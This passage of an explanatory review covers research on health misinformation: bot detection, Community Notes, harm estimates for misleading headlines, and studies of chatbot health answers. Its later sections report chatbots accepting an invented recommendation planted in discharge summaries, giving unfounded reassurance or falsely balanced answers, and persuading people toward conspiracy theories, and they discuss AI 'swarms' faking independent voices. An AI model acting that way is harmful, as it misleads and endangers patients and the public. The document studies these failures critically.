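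The method identifies groups with a lot of rapid sharing but can't tell whether software wrote a particular post. Someone who runs several groups might also paste a link into two of them within seconds. Operators who want to avoid detection can wait longer between posts, a weakness that *Coordinated link sharing on Facebook* (2025) points out in many methods of this type. Ayers and colleagues acknowledged that they could not identify who was behind the campaign and had studied one trial over a few days.

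CIDRAP's *Ghosts in the machine* went further than the study it covered. It began by calling bots the primary drivers of COVID-19 misinformation, but the study had not compared them with other sources. In the same article, Broniatowski complained that lawmakers and companies had focused on ordinary users' misinformation when they should be purging deceptive bots. Nine months earlier, he and Dredze had co-authored the paper predicting that such purges would have little effect among active vaccine accounts. Both positions may be right for the platforms they concern, but a company would spend its money quite differently depending on which one it followed.

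The letter also makes a misleading statement of its own, that the trial "demonstrated that masks are an important public health measure". The trial had found no significant reduction in infections among people advised to wear masks, and it did not test whether masks protect others. A rating of the source would not have caught this, because the study appeared in a reputable medical journal.

### Community Notes

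Dredze and Ayers later turned from studying the spread of misinformation to studying its correction. Community Notes is a system on X in which volunteers attach short corrections to posts. A note appears publicly only if contributors who have disagreed with each other about earlier notes agree that it is helpful. This rule is meant to stop one political side from using notes against the other.

A 2024 study in *JAMA*, led by Ayers with Dredze as a co-author, examined notes from the system's first year, which ended in December 2023. Only 657 of 45,783 notes were about COVID-19 vaccination. Evaluators working with an infectious disease physician checked a random sample of 205, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. They judged 97.5% entirely accurate and one note (0.5%) inaccurate. Roughly half cited highly credible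 sources such as peer-reviewed studies, and 7% cited poor ones such as blogs or tabloids.

These are good results for unpaid volunteers, but a correction needs more than accuracy. Dredze said in UC San Diego's *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* that the researchers "couldn't examine how these notes directly influenced people's beliefs or actions". He added that the characteristics they did examine have consistently predicted how effective a message is. The posts in the sample averaged about a million views each, but people who saw a post before its note appeared would not have seen the correction.

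The study also can't show how many misleading posts never received a note. Davey Smith, another co-author, said notes covered only a fraction of vaccine misinformation. A third co-author, Nimit Desai, said the notes typically addressed "obvious misinformation", which leaves out statements like the flu comparison.

### How much ambiguous content matters

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand tried to measure the effects of obvious and less obvious content in a 2024 paper in *Science*. They reasoned that a headline's harm is the amount it changes each viewer's mind multiplied by the number of people who see it. A headline with twice the effect per view of another but a hundredth of its audience does one fiftieth of the harm.

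MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes a study in which researchers showed survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured changes in their intention to get vaccinated. The strongest predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was dangerous. The researchers used these results to predict the effects of 13,206 links popular on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, then combined the predictions with view counts.

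Iyer (2024), in *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment*, reports that links fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million of 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. These links were predicted to lower vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points, compared with 2.28 points, about 46 times as much, for vaccine-sceptical links without a flag. One mainstream article, about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination, had 54.9 million views. It said the cause of death was uncertain, but many people would have seen only the headline.

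This strongly supports the view Dredze's group had taken in 2020, and it adds the estimate of harm that their studies lacked. It doesn't show that true statements did 46 times as much damage as false ones, because fact-checkers can't review everything and a link they haven't flagged may still be false. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026) describes the unflagged content as not factually inaccurate, but the lack of a flag doesn't establish that. Websites with low credibility ratings received 5.1% of the views, about 17 times as many as the flagged links, so the apparent size of the problem depends a good deal on the measure. The effects are also predictions about intentions, and the estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated comes from an exploratory analysis.

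*One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* found that in 2021, links to Children's Health Defense, formerly the World Mercury Project, appeared in more than twice as many tweets as links to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The organisation was one of the two that had bought most of the antivaccine advertisements on Facebook. It did not need to hide behind bots or false names, but it was hardly an ordinary user. Its founder, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., earned more retweets than any other verified user who shared low-credibility vaccine news.

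The sharing of political fake news was similarly concentrated. In a study that Iyer summarises, 0.3% of a panel of American voters shared 80% of the fake news on Twitter around the 2020 election, and no more than 7.1% of these "supersharers" were bots. A few committed people can therefore spread most of the plainly false news, while far more people see ambiguous headlines from ordinary news outlets.

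### The dispute over moderation

Even if accurate but misleading headlines do more harm than flagged falsehoods, *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people respond to fake news, warns against concluding that mainstream outlets should not publish vaccine-sceptical content. Many criticisms of vaccines are legitimate, and hiding them could increase distrust of the media and public institutions. Critics of moderation object that companies and health authorities had already gone too far by treating open questions as settled and restricting reasonable doubts along with invented stories.

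Allen answers that inaction also did great harm: "Lives could have been saved". Allen and Rand do not propose a general ban on sceptical content. Rand wants editors to ask whether a headline will mislead, even if it is true, and thinks that estimates of harm can help platforms weigh safety against free expression. Allen suggests that platforms review the accounts with the most followers first and invest in tools such as Community Notes. Eric Leas, a co-author of the notes study, also favours notes because they add information and leave the post in place.

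The objection is strongest against removing posts while the evidence is still uncertain, as it was with hydroxychloroquine. Broniatowski's group had itself warned that relying on credibility ratings could lead platforms to remove factual content and miss false content. The objection is weaker against corrections, which readers can judge for themselves, and against refusing to sell targeted advertising, since a group that can't buy advertisements can still post.

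The largest platforms have since moved towards the critics' position. Twitter stopped enforcing its policy on COVID-19 misinformation in November 2022. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and adopt a system modelled on Community Notes. That September, YouTube's owner told Congress that it would let creators return if they had been banned under COVID-19 rules no longer in force. These changes leave more of the correcting to volunteers. Systems like Community Notes require agreement among people who usually disagree, so they may be slow to act on claims about vaccines, where opinion often follows party lines.

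Ordinary users can also reply to misleading posts, but few have the time or confidence to write a good reply. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* describes tests of three AI writing systems designed to help them answer vaccine-sceptical posts.

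## AI-generated health content: Dredze's chatbot studies and what the troll research implies

Dredze's research on AI writing began with patients' questions rather than arguments on social media. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and write answers to prompts. Within a month of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Dredze, John Ayers and their colleagues had collected its answers for two studies.

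### ChatGPT and the physicians of Reddit

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, randomly drew 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer the public's questions. They put each question to ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. Three licensed health professionals compared each physician's answer with ChatGPT's without being told which was which.

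The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer to the physician's in 78.6% of 585 judgements. They rated 78.5% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians'. They also rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

Length explains some of the gap. ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52. When the researchers looked only at the longest physician answers, the preference for ChatGPT fell to 62%. The setting may also contribute, since a volunteer replying to a stranger has little reason to be warm. *Machine-Made Empathy?*, a letter to the journal, raised this point.

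The evaluators also co-wrote the study. Hiding the source of each answer should have limited any bias, but ChatGPT's style may have revealed which answers it wrote. In a later study of advice about medicines, *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators recognised the chatbot's answers in 209 of 210 cases, and the physicians did better than the chatbot.

For anyone interested in misinformation, the main weakness is that the evaluators considered accuracy only as part of overall quality. In one published example, a user who had swallowed a toothpick asked about the risk of dying. The physician thought it had probably reached the intestines and said to go to an emergency room if stomach pain developed. ChatGPT also advised seeking care for pain, but added that without symptoms it was "safe to assume that the toothpick has passed through your digestive system". Nothing in the exchange supports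 that reassurance, yet all three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer and gave it 4.67 out of 5 for quality.

The second study, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Responses to Public Health Questions* (Ayers, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), tested ChatGPT with 23 requests for help, such as "I am smoking; can you help me quit?" Two of its authors judged 21 of the answers to be evidence-based. Only five referred the user to a specific service, such as a helpline. Older assistants, including Siri and Alexa, had recognised just 5% of the same addiction questions.

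Fourteen of the 23 questions were about addiction, and three of those differed only in the word for marijuana. None of the 23 was about a disputed claim, such as whether vaccines cause autism, so we can't conclude much about misinformation from the result.

Dredze was optimistic about the technology at the time. In UC San Diego's *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice*, he suggested using it to train doctors in communication, help minority patients who often seek care through messages, and "build new medical safety systems".

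Both studies tested a model that is now obsolete, but later studies of similar questions had similar results. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison with a large sample of online participants, who also preferred the chatbot. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 on health questions from Reddit. Gemini's replies received more than 90% favourable ratings on nine of ten criteria, and GPT-5's did so on seven. The physicians' replies received at least 45% unfavourable ratings on nine. Both models fell short on citing sources. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

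### Measuring the accuracy of an answer

Dredze returned to the missing accuracy check in *MedScore*, written with Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025). A common automatic method uses one model to split an answer into separate claims and another to check each claim against a reference. The answer's score is the fraction of its claims that pass.

The method came from research on biographies, where a sentence like "Michael Collins was a pilot" is easy to check, but medical advice is full of conditions. An older system called FActScore took a sentence saying that doctors may recommend a specialist if certain tests are rare and extracted the claim "The tests are rare", which was only a condition in the original. MedScore uses instructions and examples that keep the condition attached to the advice.

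Huang and colleagues then scored 300 answers that a language model had written by expanding physicians' replies from r/AskDocs without changing the recommendations. With the claims MedScore extracted, the answers averaged 63% when the checker consulted medical literature and 95% when a specialised medical model relied on its own knowledge. With the claims FActScore extracted and GPT-4o as the checker, the same answers scored 32%. Huang and colleagues therefore advise against relying on any single score.

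Even with a perfect score, an answer made up of true statements could omit a warning that a patient needs, because the method checks only what an answer contains. Accurate but misleading headlines about vaccines posed much the same problem for fact-checkers.

### How models come to spread false claims

"AI misinformation" can refer to three things. A person may use a model to write falsehoods meant to deceive others, which is disinformation. A model may repeat a false claim that someone has given it. Or it may give a wrong answer to an ordinary question, without anyone intending to mislead.

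Using AI to write disinformation deliberately is the closest to what the trolls did. Menz, Modi and colleagues (2024), in *Health Disinformation Use Case Highlighting the Urgent Need for Artificial Intelligence Vigilance*, produced 102 health disinformation articles in 65 minutes with one publicly available model. This shows how quick the writing had become, but not that anyone would read or believe the articles.

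In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave nine language models more than a million prompts to test whether the models repeated false claims. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the prompts used real hospital discharge summaries with one invented recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by physicians. The researchers varied the wording of each case from neutral to emotional or leading. The recommendation added to one summary was to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, and several models accepted it.

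Many of the million prompts were versions of the same case, so the total is less impressive than it sounds. The announcement includes no error rates or model names, so it shows that the failure occurs but not how common it is. In an earlier study from the same school, a simple warning in the prompt meaningfully reduced the problem, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*.

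Wrong answers to ordinary questions are harder to study, because researchers have to choose the questions. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots ten questions in each of five areas, including vaccines and cancer. Two experts judged 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). But the researchers had designed the questions to steer the models towards misinformation, according to AONL's *Study shows AI chatbots give inaccurate medical information half of the time*. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often chatbots mislead people who ask in their own words. The models were also more than a year old when the audit appeared in April 2026.

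Some coverage also misreported the figures. George Washington University's *New Studies Raise Red Flags About Using AI Chatbots for Medical Advice* (2026), apparently describing this audit, stated that about 20% of the *incorrect* answers were potentially dangerous. The experts put 19.6% of *all* answers in the worst category, or about 40% of the problematic ones.

### Harm without a public record

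A 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT, then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. He ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His physicians could not retrieve the conversation and never learned exactly what ChatGPT had told him.

*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) begins with this case. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, two of its four authors, had earlier helped build Botometer. DeVerna and colleagues point out that doctors record their advice in patients' charts and harmful drugs lead to adverse-event reports, but only the company that runs a chatbot can see its conversations. Users may not complain, because a fluent answer gives no sign that anything is wrong. Someone wrongly reassured about a symptom may never connect a late diagnosis with the chatbot's answer.

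This is a real difference from the Russian trolls, whose public tweets researchers could still study after Twitter had deleted them.

About a third of US adults used AI for health information or advice, according to an early 2026 survey by the health research organisation KFF, which DeVerna and colleagues cite. Among those who used it for advice, 65% gave speed as a major reason and 36% said they were more comfortable looking up health questions privately. George Washington University reports an estimate from West Health and Gallup that about 14 million Americans have skipped seeing a health provider because of a chatbot's advice. The estimate doesn't separate people who missed necessary care from people who avoided an unnecessary appointment. Ayers, Dredze and their colleagues had hoped in 2023 that good answers might reduce unnecessary visits.

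The article by DeVerna and colleagues is an argument and presents no new data. If nobody outside the companies can measure the harm, it could be large or small, and the benefits are just as hard to measure. That is a good reason to want better records, but we can't use it to judge how worried to be in the meantime.

They therefore begin by proposing that users have a right to their own health conversations with a chatbot, that companies report harmful exchanges much as drug makers report side effects, and that independent researchers get access to the systems in use. Wider access would expose very private conversations, so the rules would have to specify who can see what.

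DeVerna and colleagues also want platforms to keep AI-generated health content from wide distribution until experts have vetted it. This is harder to reconcile with their point elsewhere in the article that health agencies can't possibly check the millions of personalised messages AI might produce. Vetting might work for a few widely shared videos, but a strict rule would also delay an agency's own AI-translated advice during an outbreak.

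They would also extend malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance. The 2023 public health study by Ayers, Dredze and colleagues instead suggested that agencies supply a database of recommended resources, and that the law limit the liability of companies that used it. The two proposals are compatible if the protection covers only the recommended material, but the 2023 proposal depends on the agencies being reliable. In 2026 the physician Céline Gounder asked the US government's chatbot 37 questions about vaccines, autism and other subjects. She reported a mixture of right and wrong answers in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*.

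### Troll accounts and AI-written content compared

Dredze does not seem to have commented publicly on AI-written misinformation. The comparisons here apply the research on trolls and bots to a new case, and the inferences are not his.

The clearest change is the cost of writing posts. The Internet Research Agency paid employees to write them, and a model can write similar text for almost nothing. DeVerna and colleagues expect sellers of unproven remedies and hostile states to take advantage of this. But the agency's #VaccinateUS messages drew almost no replies, and a thousand more like them would presumably have failed too. Cheap text helps more if an operator can try many approaches and find one that works.

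AI could also support far more personas than the nine broad types the trolls used. DeVerna and colleagues warn of AI "swarms", coordinated groups of software agents that make one health claim seem to come from many independent people. If Walter and colleagues were right that the trolls used vaccine tweets to make their characters believable, software that keeps thousands of characters consistent would help trolls even if no single post persuaded anyone.

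A fake doctor may be an especially effective persona. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, participants perceived the most empathy in chatbot answers that they believed a physician had written. The answers were ordinary replies to patients, so we don't know whether participants would have believed a false claim presented the same way. "AI influencers" with authoritative-sounding health messages already reach millions of users, according to DeVerna and colleagues, but that doesn't show that viewers believed them.

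Detection by posting pattern is likely to become less useful. Botometer, or a search for identical links posted seconds apart, has less to detect when software words each post differently and behaves more like a person. The large group of accounts the 2018 study could not classify would probably be even harder to interpret today.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text wouldn't show who is behind a post or whether it is true. Many people use AI to edit their own sincere opinions, and a health agency may use it to translate accurate advice. The firmest evidence about the trolls in 2018 came from Twitter's own list of accounts, and platforms still hold information about their users that outside researchers lack.

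A chatbot can create false balance within a single answer, whereas the trolls' tweets were balanced only in total. Tiller's audit found that chatbots often set scientific and unscientific claims side by side, according to Rediff's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Provide Inaccurate Health Advice* (2026). Such an answer resembles the falsely balanced news reports in the research on lost trust much more than a single tweet does, so that research may apply better to chatbots than to Russian trolls, although nobody needs to intend the effect.

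Measuring exposure matters for both AI-written posts and chatbot answers, but in different ways. Adam Dunn's objection to counting bot tweets would also apply to counting AI-written posts, since many of them may reach almost nobody. But a chatbot's answer is nearly always read by the person who asked for it. If a bot network publishes 100,000 false posts that nobody reads, and a chatbot answers a million vaccine questions and gets 1% wrong, the network has produced ten times as many falsehoods. Yet only the chatbot has misled anyone, up to 10,000 people.

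Researchers now have difficulty measuring either kind of exposure. The companies keep chatbot conversations private, and social media platforms have withdrawn much of the data access that made studies like Dunn's possible. DeVerna and colleagues note that AI contributed to this withdrawal by making users' posts valuable as training data.

### Using AI to correct false beliefs

The same technology can work against misinformation. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people talk with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about a fifth on average, and the change lasted at least two months. A model can respond to the particular evidence a person finds convincing, for as long as the person wants to continue, which a general public health message can't do.

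On X, users ask the built-in chatbot Grok about posts, and its replies, including any corrections, are visible to people who never asked. DeVerna and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that such systems can give accurate guidance and correct dangerous claims. Unlike a Community Note, a chatbot's reply doesn't have to wait for political opponents to agree, but it also lacks that check.

Costello and other researchers reported in 2026 that language models can also effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories. Models used for fact-checking may do harm too. In an earlier experiment by DeVerna's team, a language model correctly identified most false headlines, but seeing its verdicts did not make participants better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. Participants believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labeled them false, and believed false headlines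 more when the model's verdict was uncertain.
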